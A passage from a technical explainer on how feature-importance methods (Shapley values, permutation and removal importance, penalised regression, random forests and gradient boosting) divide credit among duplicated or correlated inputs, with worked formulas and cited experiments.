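Shapley values divide explained variance instead. With exact copies, the groups would be worth 9, 4 and 1, which gives 0.75 for each version of A and 1 for each version of B and for C. A's versions come last, as the experiment found, but B and C tie. Small effects of noise and estimation decide their order, so the complete reversal is less general than it looks. The group totals are in the right order by a wide margin.

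Even an input that determines the target completely can lose most of its score to inputs that are only moderately correlated with it. In another example from the paper, $Y=X_1$ and every other input is $0.5X_1$ plus independent noise, scaled to have variance 1. The average of many such inputs reveals $X_1$ almost exactly. With explained variance as the value, $X_1$ scores

$$\phi_1=\frac1K\sum_{m=0}^{K-1}\frac{3}{m+3}$$

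when there are $K$ inputs in total. That is 1 when $X_1$ is alone, 0.48 with nine other inputs and 0.11 with 99. Catav and colleagues present the decline towards zero as a failure to recognise a perfect predictor. But the other 99 inputs score only about 0.009 each, so anyone reading the ranking would still find $X_1$ far ahead.

### When adding up the group doesn't help

Shapley values do worse on the three-way sign task. Six inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the target is the sign of $f_1\times f_2\times f_3$, so the other three inputs are irrelevant. The model receives $f_1$ with a little noise, and in a second setting it also receives two more noisy versions of $f_1$. Catav and colleagues generated 100,000 examples and used the test accuracy of a small neural network as the value. With all the inputs, accuracy was 97.2 per cent in the first setting and 98.5 per cent in the second.

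In the first setting, MCI, the refit Shapley value and SAGE all gave $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ about equal importance. In the second setting, only MCI still gave the versions of $f_1$ about the same importance as $f_2$ and $f_3$. Replacing the network with a random forest changed the SAGE scores but not the other two methods' results.

The noise-free version of the task is the "both needed" game with a third necessary ingredient, so its scores are easy to calculate. Before the copies are added, each of the three inputs gets a third of the value. Adding two copies of $f_1$ makes five relevant inputs, and the $f_1$ group receives credit only if $f_2$ and $f_3$ occupy the first two places among them, which happens in one order out of ten. The group total falls from 1/3 to 1/10, each of the three versions of $f_1$ scores 1/30, and $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.45 each. Adding up the copies' scores corrected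 the ranking in the linear simulation, but it doesn't here. An analyst who reports group totals has to treat the three versions as a single input from the start to give the group its original third.

Scoring each input alone was the only method with a perfect record in the gene-copying test, but it gave every input in the sign task a score of zero, because no single input carries information about the sign of the product. A method can therefore be completely unaffected by copies simply because it ignores all relationships among the inputs.

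### Related blood measurements

The last experiment uses naturally related measurements instead of artificial copies. Catav and colleagues used gradient-boosted trees and 20 features chosen by medical experts to predict mortality among 7,889 patients hospitalised with a bloodstream infection. They measured value by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which reflects how well the model ranks patients by risk. They scored the features with and without five measurements related to the red blood cell count, including haemoglobin and haematocrit. The absolute correlations among these five measurements ranged from 0.22 to 0.92.

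Without the five related features, all three methods ranked the red blood cell count fifth or sixth. Adding them cut its score by 46% under the refit Shapley value, where it fell one place, and by 47% under SAGE, where it fell two. Under MCI, its score rose by 32% and it moved up one place. SAGE gave haemoglobin a score of about zero and another of the related measurements a negative score, which Catav and colleagues call clinically troubling.

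These figures are weaker evidence about redundancy than the tests with copies. Adding the five features raised the AUC from 0.78 to 0.80, so they weren't wholly redundant, and some may deserve credit of their own. Catav and colleagues also rescaled each method's scores to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the factor of 1.32 reflects changes in the highest and lowest scores as well as any change in the red blood cell count's own score.

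## How permutation, removal and linear coefficients respond to a copy

Shapley values average an input's gain over many subsets. Permutation and removal importance each make a single comparison, so a few lines of algebra are enough to predict how they respond to a copy. If the model is refit, however, the prediction depends on how training divides the weight between the original column and its copy.

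### How training divides the weight

Suppose a linear model needs a total weight of $B$ on floor area. Least squares alone can't decide how to divide it into $w_1$ for the original and $w_2$ for the copy, but many regression methods add a penalty on large weights, which can settle the choice. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and

$$w_1^2+w_2^2=\frac{B^2}{2}+\frac{(w_1-w_2)^2}{2}.$$

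The first term is the same however the weight is divided, and the second is smallest when $w_1=w_2$, so ridge regression divides the weight equally. If $B=2$, the sum of the squared weights is 2 for weights of 1 and 1, 4 for weights of 2 and 0, and 10 for weights of 3 and −1.

The lasso penalises $|w_1|+|w_2|$ instead. This sum equals $|B|$ whenever neither weight has the opposite sign to $B$, so for $B = 2$, weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, and 1.5 and 0.5 all give 2. Weights with opposite signs give a larger sum (3 and −1 give 4), but the penalty doesn't otherwise determine the division, which therefore depends on the fitting algorithm. An algorithm that updates one weight at a time, starting from zero, puts all the weight on whichever of two adjacent copies it updates first.

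The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, adds the lasso and ridge penalties. The lasso penalty is the same however the weight is divided between the copies, as long as both shares have the same sign. The ridge penalty therefore determines the minimum, and the equal division is again the only one. Zou and Hastie proved that every strictly convex penalty of this kind gives identical columns identical weights. If a solution had unequal weights, swapping them would give another solution with the same fit and penalty. Averaging the two would keep the fit but lower the penalty, so neither could be optimal.

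A copy can also change the total weight. Breheny's lecture notes, *High dimensional data analysis*, use an example with two rows, whose outcomes are 1 and −1, and two identical columns that also contain 1 and −1. With a lasso penalty of $\lambda<1$, any same-sign weights that add up to $1-\lambda$ are optimal, and a single column would get the same total. The elastic net gives each column $(1-\lambda_1)/(2+\lambda_2)$, where $\lambda_1$ is the lasso penalty and $\lambda_2$ the ridge penalty, while a single column would get $(1-\lambda_1)/(1+\lambda_2)$. With $\lambda_1=0.2$ and $\lambda_2=1$, the weight is 0.40 before the copy and 0.27 on each column afterwards, 0.53 in all. Splitting the weight between two columns lowers the ridge penalty, so the model shrinks the pair's total weight less than it shrank the original's. The original's weight approaches exactly half its earlier value only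 as the ridge penalty approaches zero.

Zou and Hastie bounded the difference between the weights that the basic form of the elastic net gives to two near-copies, provided the weights have the same sign. If the standardised inputs have correlation $\rho$, the difference is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$ times the sum of the absolute outcomes, so it shrinks to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. The lasso does not guarantee that near-copies get similar weights.

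The strength of the penalty matters as much as the closeness of the copy. Let the outcome depend on an original with variance 1, and let the near-copy carry added noise with variance $s^2$. Adding a ridge penalty of $\lambda(w^2+w'^2)$ to the expected squared error gives

$$\frac{w'}{w}=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+s^2},$$

where $w'$ is the near-copy's weight and $w$ the original's. For $s=0.1$ and a penalty of 1, the ratio is 0.99, almost an equal division. With a penalty of 0.0001 it is 0.01, and the original keeps nearly everything. Two analysts who insert the same near-copy can therefore get opposite results from ridge regression simply because they tuned it differently.

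### Half the coefficient, a quarter of the score

Permutation importance replaces an input's value $x$ with a shuffled value $\tilde x$, which changes a linear prediction by $w(\tilde x-x)$. The shuffled value has the same variance as the real one and is independent of it, so the average squared change is $2w^2\operatorname{Var}(x)$. As long as the model's errors are uncorrelated with the inputs, the squared error rises by exactly this amount:

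$$\mathrm{PFI}=2w^2\operatorname{Var}(x).$$

Gregorutti and colleagues derived this for the ideal regression function, while Hooker and Mentch derived it for a least-squares fit scored on its own training data. The score is proportional to the square of the weight, so halving the weight quarters the score. The table shows the effect for floor area with variance 1 and a total weight of 2.

| Weights | Original | Copy | Sum of the two scores | Both columns shuffled together |
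|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, before the copy | 8 | – | 8 | 8 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 and 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 and −1 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 8 |

Splitting the weight equally between a feature and one copy leaves each column with a quarter of the original score and halves the group total. With $k$ copies, each column keeps $1/(k+1)^2$ of the original score and the group keeps $1/(k+1)$. Another input with variance 1 and a weight of 1.2 scores 2.88 with or without copies, so one copy is enough to move that input ahead of floor area. A copy changes another input's score only if it changes that input's weight.

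Applying the same permutation to both columns keeps the two values in each row equal and restores the full 8, however the weight is divided between them. The prediction then changes by $(w_1+w_2)(\tilde x-x)$, which depends on the weights only through their sum. Two separate permutations would instead give $w_1^2+w_2^2+(w_1+w_2)^2$, or 6 for weights of 1 and 1.

Whether the group total falls by half depends on the scale of the score. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, take the square root of the rise in error, which makes the score proportional to the weight. On that scale, floor area scores 2.83 before the copy. If the weight is then split equally between the two columns, each scores 1.41, so the group total doesn't change. Predicting the result of a copy test therefore requires knowing which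 version the software reports.

The quartering of permutation importance also applies only to squared error. Gregorutti and colleagues point out that in classification, shuffling an input raises the error only where it changes the predicted class. For example, a classifier might take three identical columns of zeros and ones and predict the majority value in each row. Shuffling any one column leaves the other two in agreement, so no prediction changes. All three columns therefore have zero permutation importance, although together they determine every prediction.

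### Correlations below 1

Gregorutti and colleagues extended the calculation to correlated inputs. Take two inputs with variance 1 and correlation $c$, each of which has covariance $t$ with the outcome. The best linear weights satisfy

$$w_1+c\,w_2=t,\qquad c\,w_1+w_2=t,$$

so both equal $t/(1+c)$, and each input scores

$$2\left(\frac{t}{1+c}\right)^2.$$

With $t=0.7$, the score is 0.98 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.44 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.27 at 0.9. As $c$ approaches 1 it falls to 0.245, a quarter of its starting value, in agreement with the result for an exact copy. For $p$ inputs that all have correlation $c$ with one another, the score is

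$$2\left(\frac{t}{1-c+pc}\right)^2.$$

At a correlation of 0.5, ten such inputs score only 0.03 each. Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formulas with random forests of 1,000 trees. The forests' scores, averaged over 100 simulations, closely followed the predicted curves, including in a series with up to 62 correlated inputs.

The decline can push strong inputs below weaker ones in the ranking. In one example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 each have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome, and four independent inputs each have a covariance of 0.6. The formula gives each of the correlated inputs a score of 0.27 and each of the other four a score of 0.72. An analyst who dropped the lowest-scoring inputs in one pass would lose the two best predictors. Gregorutti and colleagues recommend dropping one input at a time and recomputing the scores after each step.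 After one of the correlated inputs is dropped, the other's score rises to 0.98, the highest.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. With $t=0.2$, each input scores 0.08 at a correlation of 0 and 8 at a correlation of −0.9. In the second case, both weights are 2 and the inputs' contributions mostly cancel, so shuffling one input removes the cancellation and causes large errors. A negated copy is a different case because its covariance with the outcome has the opposite sign to the original's.

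### Two ways to raise a correlation

Hooker and Mentch's ten-input simulation seems to contradict these formulas. Five inputs had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Raising the correlation between two of the first five to 0.9 didn't lower their permutation importance in a linear model. In random forests and neural networks, the two often ranked above the input with a coefficient of 1.2.

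For linear models, the studies disagree because they hold different quantities constant. Gregorutti and colleagues vary the correlation $c$ while keeping each input's covariance with the outcome at $t$, so the weights have to shrink as the correlation rises. Hooker and Mentch keep the true coefficients at 1. If two inputs both have coefficient $w$ and variance 1, their covariance with the outcome is $t=w(1+c)$. Substituting this into the formula gives $2w^2$, which doesn't depend on the correlation.

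| | Correlation | Each coefficient | Each covariance with the outcome | Each score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Covariance held fixed | 0.9 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Coefficients held fixed | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |

The middle row covers adding a copy of a feature to an existing dataset. The outcome is already fixed, and the copy has the same covariance with it as the original, so the coefficients must change. A near-copy with added noise shares the weight less evenly, depending on where the noise is. A simulation with fixed coefficients instead generates a new outcome for each correlation, and the two inputs together contribute more to that outcome as their correlation rises. It therefore tests how a method treats two correlated causes, not how it treats duplicated information.

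### Predictions where there are no data

The extra importance in forests and neural networks comes partly from extrapolation, or predicting where there is little or no training data. When two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the training rows lie close to a diagonal line, and shuffling one column scatters them over the whole square. Much of the score then depends on the model's predictions in the two corners that had almost no training data.

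Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with an outcome that depended only on $x_1$ and an irrelevant second input, $x_2$, whose correlation with $x_1$ was 0.9. They trained forests on 200 rows. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended on $x_1$ alone, but in the empty corners they depended on both inputs. A tree has to assign each corner the average outcome of some training rows, and those rows come from one end of the diagonal or the other, depending on which input the tree split on. Shuffling $x_2$ therefore changed the predictions, so $x_2$ was assigned importance despite having no effect on the outcome. The neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely from one trained network to the next, which also raised the apparent importance.

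Bladen and colleagues give a further reason why forests assign too much importance to a correlated pair that does affect the outcome. Suppose two highly correlated inputs and two independent ones all have a coefficient of 2. A tree splits on one input at a time, and either input from the pair carries nearly the effect of both, as if its coefficient were 4, so the tree tends to use it for the early splits. If the pair's coefficients have opposite signs, their effects cancel and the forest assigns the pair too little importance.

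More data only partly corrects the exaggeration. Hooker and Mentch increased the number of rows from 100 to 5,000 in a variant where the pair had coefficients of 0.8, which made their correct rank fourth from the bottom. The exaggeration disappeared when the correlation was weak, but when it was strong the average rank fell no lower than fifth.

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) repeated the ten-input test and reproduced only part of the 2019 result. The pair's importance again rose in random forests, but in neural networks it stayed close to the value for independent inputs. The networks explained about 99 per cent of the outcome's variance on new data, and the forests about 85 per cent. So the 2019 result for neural networks doesn't always hold, though good accuracy on ordinary rows doesn't guarantee sensible predictions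 in the corners.

### Removal importance falls to zero

Removal importance is zero for an original and its exact copy alike, because after retraining either one can replace the other.

A near-copy leaves a little behind. Let $y=bx+\text{noise}$, where $x$ has variance 1, and let the near-copy be $x'=x+s\,n$, where $n$ is independent noise with variance 1. Without $x$, the best weight on $x'$ is $b/(1+s^2)$, and the variance that the model can no longer explain is

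$$b^2-\frac{b^2}{1+s^2}=\frac{b^2s^2}{1+s^2}.$$

With $s=0.1$, dropping $x$ raises the loss by $0.0099\,b^2$. Without the near-copy, the increase would be $b^2$, so the near-copy removes 99 per cent of the original's score. Dropping the near-copy leaves the loss unchanged, because it adds no information beyond $x$. Even with noise as large as the signal ($s=1$), the original keeps only half of its score. The original's permutation importance is $2b^2$ in all these cases, as long as the model has learned the ideal weights.

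Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the general rule for a linear model. An input's removal importance is its squared coefficient multiplied by the variance that the other inputs can't predict:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=\beta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[(X_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j\mid X_{-j}])^2\bigr].$$

They call the effect of the second factor "correlation distortion". They consider the zero for a copy technically correct, but a reader could easily conclude from it that the outcome doesn't depend on the input at all.

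The same factor appears in the $t$-statistic of ordinary regression, which is a coefficient divided by its standard error. Bladen and colleagues found that the square root of removal importance is proportional to the $t$-statistic, whereas the square root of permutation importance follows the coefficient. Their derivation relies on a conjecture about how the remaining coefficients change when a feature is removed, but for normally distributed inputs the relation also follows from Verdinelli and Wasserman's formula.

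Removing a copy gives a score of exactly zero only if the removal leaves the rest of the training unaffected, and ridge regression breaks this condition. With $b=1$ and a ridge penalty of 1 on the scale of the expected squared error, one column gets a weight of ½, and two copies get ⅓ each. The total weight is closer to the true value of 1 with two columns, so the avoidable error is 0.11 instead of 0.25. Dropping either copy therefore raises the error by 0.14, although the two are identical. A small positive score for a copy in a refit test may reflect only this change in shrinkage.

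### Conditional permutation and corrected removal

Conditional permutation avoids extrapolation by drawing only plausible replacement values for $x$. For a linear model, the score becomes

$$2\beta_j^2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(X_j\mid X_{-j})\bigr].$$

When the table contains an exact copy of floor area, conditional permutation can only replace each value with itself, so the prediction doesn't change and both columns score zero. For the near-copy with $s=0.1$, the original column scores $0.0198\,b^2$, twice its removal importance. Hooker and Mentch showed that in linear models, conditional permutation, removal, and retraining on a shuffled column give the same importance, apart from this factor of 2 and a small estimation error. Conditional permutation therefore remedies extrapolation but still lowers the scores of copied features as severely as removal does.

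Conditional permutation also needs a good model of how the inputs depend on one another. Gregorutti and colleagues considered an early version for random forests too slow for several hundred inputs. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation. They use ranks to convert each input to a normal distribution, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors and convert the result back. They prove that the artificial rows have the right distribution if the converted inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. In the ten-input test, the correct conditional score for each input in the correlated pair falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. The method's scores were close to the correct ones for linear models and neural networks, and varied more for forests.

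An example with house prices in Boston shows how much the choice of method can matter. A linear regression with interaction terms explained about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data. Ordinary permutation gave the model's top-ranked input, a measure of residential zoning, a score of about 220, although the variance of the prices was only 84. Shuffling the prediction errors reduced the score to 0.72. A version based on knockoffs, which should also produce plausible rows, gave a score of 54. These last two scores differ by a factor of 75 on the same model, so at least one of the two methods must have generated rows that were far from realistic.

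Another approach is to correct removal importance for correlation. Verdinelli and Wasserman divide it by the variance of the input that the other inputs can't predict, which gives the squared coefficient in a linear model. For an exact copy, this means dividing zero by zero. They accept this because they think the importance of a perfectly duplicated input can't be estimated and a method should report that. In their earlier *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), they defined a more thorough correction, the value that removal importance would take if the input were independent of all the others. They call this correction a Faustian bargain, and computing it requires predictions for input combinations that the data don't contain. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that, for a perfect predictor and squared error, ordinary permutation importance is exactly twice this corrected quantity before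 rescaling. Correcting removal importance this way therefore amounts to using permutation importance, with the same extrapolation problem.

Removing related inputs together avoids both difficulties. Dropping the original and its copy gives the full importance of $b^2$, and no model predicts for an impossible house. When the groups aren't known in advance, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, adding the input most correlated with the group at each step, and plotting the group's removal importance as it grows. A steep rise after the first few additions suggests that the single-input score was low because of redundancy, but the score can also rise because a newly added input has an effect of its own.

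### Noise columns that improve the model

Removal importance depends on the assumption that an input must carry information if a model predicts better with it than without it. Mentch and Zhou (2020), in *Getting Better from Worse*, showed that this assumption can fail. They used bagging, which trains many decision trees on random resamples of the rows and averages their predictions. They added up to 250 columns with no further information about the outcome to a table with five useful inputs and 100 rows. Some of these columns were pure noise, and others were near-copies of a useful input, with correlations of up to 0.99.

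When the outcome was very noisy, the extra columns improved accuracy on new data, and with about 50 of them, bagging usually outperformed even the best-tuned random forest. As the outcome became more predictable, columns of pure noise stopped helping, while correlated columns helped for longer. Mentch and Zhou also added more noise to the outcome in 14 real datasets. In 12 of these, bagging with the extra columns soon outperformed ordinary bagging.

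The extra columns act as a kind of penalty. By chance, some of them look useful at a given split and displace a real input, so the trees fit the training data less closely. For linear regression, Mentch and Zhou cite a theorem by Kobak and colleagues that adding noise columns with a suitably small variance becomes exactly equivalent to ridge regression as the number of columns goes to infinity.

A test that compares a model's errors with and without the added columns can wrongly identify them as important. With a 5 per cent threshold, this should happen in one trial in 20, but in Mentch and Zhou's simulations it happened in nearly 30 per cent of trials when the outcome was noisy and many columns were added. For near-copies of existing columns, the false alarms persisted even when the outcome was more predictable. A positive removal score for an inserted column is therefore weak evidence that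 the model has gained information from it.

Replacing the columns under test with fresh noise, instead of dropping them, keeps the size of the table constant. This brought the false alarms back to about 5 per cent, but only when the replacements came from the same distribution as the columns they replaced. When Mentch and Zhou used independent noise to replace columns that had a correlation of 0.7 with a useful input, the test flagged the original columns as important in most trials, except when the outcome was very noisy. Shuffling a near-copy causes the same problem, because it removes the correlation with the input it copies. A fairer replacement is a new near-copy of the same input, made with the same amount of fresh noise.

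## How random forests and gradient boosting respond to a copy

A penalty on large weights can determine how a linear model divides credit between identical columns, but decision trees have no such weights. At each node, the training algorithm splits on a single column. If two columns are identical, splitting either one at the same threshold sends the same rows to each side and reduces impurity equally, so a tie-breaking rule decides which column gets the credit. Some software keeps the first of several equally good splits, while other software searches the columns in random order. The predictions for real houses are the same whichever column is chosen.

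In a random forest, each node considers only $K$ inputs, drawn at random. Louppe (2014), in *Understanding Random Forests*, points out that a copy doesn't affect which split wins if every input is a candidate. With fewer candidates, a copy gives the original's information a better chance of being available. Among $p$ inputs, the original is a candidate with probability $K/p$. After one copy, at least one of the two columns is a candidate with probability

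$$1-\frac{(p-K)(p+1-K)}{p(p+1)}.$$

If a random forest has nine inputs and draws three candidates at each node, floor area has a 33 per cent chance of being a candidate, as does every other input. Adding a copy of floor area raises its chance to 53 per cent and lowers each other input's to 30 per cent. Adding five copies instead changes these figures to 85 and 21 per cent. The forest may predict better if the copied input is informative, but copying an irrelevant one increases the risk of overfitting.

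Random candidate selection also weakens the effect of the tie-breaking rule. In the nine-input example with one copy, both floor-area columns are candidates together at only 7 per cent of nodes, and each is a candidate without the other at 23 per cent. If floor area always gives the best split when it is available, and ties always go to the original, the original gets 56 per cent of the floor-area splits and the copy gets 44 per cent. If every column were a candidate at every node, the original would get all of them.

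### Impurity importance in totally randomised trees

Louppe obtained exact results for a simplified forest of totally randomised trees. At each node, the algorithm picks an input at random from those it hasn't yet used on that branch, makes one new branch for each of the input's values, and continues until it has used every input. With unlimited data, infinitely many trees and entropy as the impurity, input $X_j$ scores

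$$\mathrm{Imp}(X_j)=\sum_{k=0}^{p-1}\frac{1}{\binom{p}{k}(p-k)}\sum_{|B|=k}I(X_j;Y\mid B).$$

Here $B$ is a set of $k$ other inputs already used higher on the branch, and $I(X_j;Y\mid B)$ is the information, in bits, that $X_j$ adds about the target once $B$ is known. The scores add up to all the information that the inputs together carry about the target. The formula is the Shapley value with mutual information as the worth of a set of inputs, so the results for Shapley games also apply.

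A copy multiplies each term of the original's score by

$$\frac{p-k}{p+1}.$$

If $k$ other inputs come before the original in an ordering of the $p$ inputs, the copy can be inserted in $p+1$ places, of which $p-k$ are after the original. In the remaining places, the copy comes first and the original adds nothing.

With seven inputs, the original keeps 7/8 of its contribution at the top of a tree but 1/8 at the bottom. The original and its copy together keep $2(p-k)/(p+1)$ of each term, which averages 1 over all levels. As in other Shapley games, their total therefore rises if the input contributes more near the top and falls if it contributes more after other inputs. For any other input, terms shrink when $B$ excludes the copied input and grow when $B$ includes it.

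The exclusive-or problem shows the second effect at its strongest. The target is 1 if two fair coin flips differ and 0 if they match, as in the earlier Shapley game where both inputs are needed. Each flip initially scores 1/2, all from the $k=1$ term. Adding a copy of the first flip multiplies that term by $(2-1)/(2+1)$, or 1/3, so each version of the first flip scores 1/6 and the second flip gets the remaining 2/3.

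Louppe's other example is the seven-segment display of a digital clock. Seven inputs record which segments are lit, and the target is the digit shown, with all ten digits equally likely. The lower-left segment, lit only for 0, 2, 6 and 8, has the highest score, 0.656 bits out of a total of 3.32. By the formula, adding one copy of this input should lower its score to 0.38, 57 per cent of the original, and the pair should total 0.75. With five copies, each of the six versions should score 0.15, and all six together 0.88.

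The segment's score fell each time Louppe added copies, and with five or more copies it was lower than any other segment's. The other segments' scores stayed about the same or fell slightly. In the exclusive-or experiment, the uncopied input's score rose as copies of the other input were added. Adding up the scores of all six versions of the segment would still have made it the most important, but the same sum in the exclusive-or problem would understate the copied input's importance.

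Louppe calls this work exploratory and advises taking the conclusions "with a grain of salt" until further experiments confirm them. The formulas have proofs, so the main doubt is how well they apply to ordinary forests.

### What changes in ordinary forests

Ordinary forests split each node on the best of several candidate inputs, which matters most for near-copies. Suppose the target is a fair coin flip, the original always equals it, and a near-copy agrees with it in 99 per cent of rows. The near-copy alone gives 0.92 bits of information about the target. In totally randomised trees, the original scores 0.54 and the near-copy 0.46. If each node considers both columns, the first split is always on the original, which leaves nothing for the near-copy to explain. The original then scores 1 and the near-copy 0, an effect Louppe calls masking.

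Adding a column of pure noise can partly undo the masking. If each node still draws two candidates, now from three columns, the first draw leaves out the original in a third of the trees, and the tree splits on the near-copy instead. The near-copy's share of the total score rises from zero to 0.31, and the original's falls to 0.69.

The number of candidates, $K$, affects scores even without a copy. In the digit problem, raising $K$ from 1 to 7 increased the lower-left segment's score from 0.66 to 0.84 and cut the weakest segment's from 0.22 to 0.12. If software sets $K$ from the number of columns, adding any column can therefore change the scores by changing $K$. For a copy test, it is safer to set $K$ by hand and report it.

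Two-way splits can also give different scores to columns that carry the same information about the target. In another of Louppe's examples, the first input is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, the target is 0 if that input is 0 and 1 otherwise, and the second input equals the target. With one branch for each value, both inputs score 0.46 bits. With randomly chosen two-way splits, the first scores 0.38 and the second 0.54. Splitting the first input between 1 and 2 leaves both target values in the group that contains 0 and 1, and the next split may use the second input. A recoded copy with fewer distinct values can therefore score higher than its original.

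With limited data, even an irrelevant column acquires impurity importance. If it has $c$ distinct values and the target has two classes, its average apparent gain at a node with $n$ rows is about

$$\frac{c-1}{2n\ln 2}$$

bits. For a 20-valued column this is 0.11 bits at 120 rows and about four times as much at 30. Louppe trained forests on 120 rows with five inputs unrelated to the target. The scores added up to the full 1 bit of uncertainty in the target, and the inputs with the most distinct values scored nearly three times as much as the binary one. In fully grown trees, then, even a shuffled copy takes credit from other inputs. Stopping the trees early reduces the problem, because the least reliable gains come from small nodes deep in the tree.

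### First-mover bias in gradient boosting

Gradient boosting trains its trees one after another. Each new tree predicts the residuals, the errors left by the trees before it, and the algorithm adds only a fraction of that tree's output, set by the learning rate, to the running prediction.

According to the documentation of XGBoost, a widely used boosting library, if two inputs are perfectly correlated, about half of a random forest's trees will use one and half the other. Boosting will instead put all the importance on a single input, because it tends not to return to a relationship it has already learned. The documentation adds that "reality is not always that simple", and for exact copies the argument is incomplete. With a small learning rate, one tree captures only part of a relationship, so later trees do have to return to it. Identical columns then fit the residuals equally well, whichever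 column the earlier trees used, so the choice in each tree depends on the tie-breaking rule. If ties go to the first column in the table, that column can receive all the importance, but random tie-breaking or random column sampling divides the splits about equally, even within one boosted model.

History can matter when the columns are closely correlated but not identical. Caraker and colleagues call the effect first-mover bias and explain it as follows:

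1. Two inputs, A and B, are almost equally useful, and a chance feature of the sample leads the first tree to split on A.
2. The split removes part of the signal that A and B share, so both become less useful for predicting the residuals.
3. The remaining pattern fits A slightly better than B, because a split on A shaped it.
4. Later trees choose A more often, and the small advantage accumulates over hundreds of trees.

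Their algebra supports this only weakly. It replaces trees with linear fits on one input at a time and sets $y=A+\text{noise}$, where A and B have variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. After a first step on A with learning rate $\eta$, the gains available from the residuals are

$$\text{A: }(1-\eta)^2,\qquad \text{B: }\rho^2(1-\eta)^2.$$

After the first step, A's gain is $1/\rho^2$ times B's, or 1.23 times at a correlation of 0.9. The ratio was the same before that step because the outcome depends on A alone. If the outcome depends equally on both inputs, a first step on A leaves B with the larger gain, and the fits alternate between them. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the thresholds, depth and column sampling of real boosted trees break the alternation. The case for first-mover bias therefore depends on experiments.

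The most direct experiment varied the number of trees at a correlation of 0.9 and recorded the leading input's share of the importance in its group of five. In a single boosted model, this share grew steadily with the number of trees. It stayed flat when the researchers spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged their importance scores.

### Stability across retrained models

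The larger experiment used the grouped data described earlier, with 5,000 rows and 50 inputs in ten groups of five. In each of 50 repetitions, Caraker and colleagues generated new data, trained XGBoost models and ranked the inputs by their mean absolute SHAP values. They measured stability as the average Spearman correlation between rankings from different repetitions, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. They also measured unevenness within each group as the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean.

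One method explained the best of 30 tuned models, and another explained a single very large model with about 15,000 trees. A third averaged the SHAP values of 30 models that differed only in their random seeds. The researchers' method, DASH, trains 200 models with varied settings and limits each tree to 10 to 50 per cent of the columns. It then discards the models that predict poorly and averages the SHAP values of a subset of the rest, typically about a dozen, that rely on different inputs.

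| Method | Stability, correlation 0 | Stability, 0.9 | Stability, 0.95 | Unevenness, 0 | Unevenness, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very large model | 0.955 | 0.938 | 0.927 | 0.170 | 0.258 |
| Best single model | 0.972 | 0.958 | 0.952 | 0.163 | 0.232 |
| Average over 30 seeds | 0.975 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.169 | 0.180 |
| DASH | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 | 0.153 | 0.175 |

Correlation made the single models less stable but had little effect on the averages. Plain averaging over seeds did as well as DASH, which suggests that independent training matters more than how DASH selects its models.

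The stability figures depend little on how inputs are ranked within a group. If every run put the ten groups in the right order but shuffled the five inputs within each at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.99. Most of the fall to 0.958 or 0.938 must therefore come from inputs in different groups changing places. The unevenness figures are closer to what a copy test measures, and they show the same pattern.

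The very large model is also an imperfect control. At a correlation of 0.9, its prediction error was 0.733, compared with 0.591 for DASH, and it was the least stable method even with uncorrelated inputs, so some of its instability may come from a poor fit. The experiment that varied the number of trees is better evidence that sequential training concentrates importance.

On real data the differences were sometimes much larger. In a breast-cancer dataset with 30 features, where 21 pairs of features had correlations above 0.9, stability was 0.38 for the best single model, 0.86 for the average over seeds and 0.93 for DASH. Only the seeds changed between these repetitions. On California house prices, where the features were less correlated, the best single model reached 0.97 and DASH 0.98, a difference that was not statistically significant.

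Averaging has a drawback when one column deserves more credit than another. In a separate simulation, the outcome depended only on one input, and a second input was a noisy stand-in for it. At a correlation of 0.9, the stand-in received 6.8 per cent of the total importance in the best single model, 7.4 per cent in the average over seeds and 8.9 per cent in DASH. At 0.95, DASH's figure rose to 17.3 per cent, probably partly because DASH leaves columns out of its trees, and a tree built without the original has to use the stand-in. An analyst who expects a near-copy to score close to zero would consider this a fault.

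### The impossibility theorem

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker and colleagues ask what any ranking of correlated inputs can achieve when retraining changes their order. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it places one input above another whenever the model's scores do.
- It is *stable* if the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is *complete* if it puts every pair of inputs in order, without ties.

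The theorem assumes that for any two inputs in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can have all three properties.

A ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful at once if one model gives floor area's original column a score of 6 and its copy 0, while a second model gives them 0 and 6. A complete ranking must put one of the columns first. If that is the original, a stable ranking must also put the original first for the second model, but a ranking faithful to the second model must put the copy first. Putting the copy first leads to the same contradiction with the first model.

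The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption, so it matters when the assumption holds. If two columns are exact copies, swapping their roles in a model gives another model with the same predictions on real data, and their interventional Shapley values swap too. Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem because they give identical columns the same score in every model. Caraker and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies to conditional values when correlated inputs have equal causal effects, but they consider correlations below 1, not exact copies.

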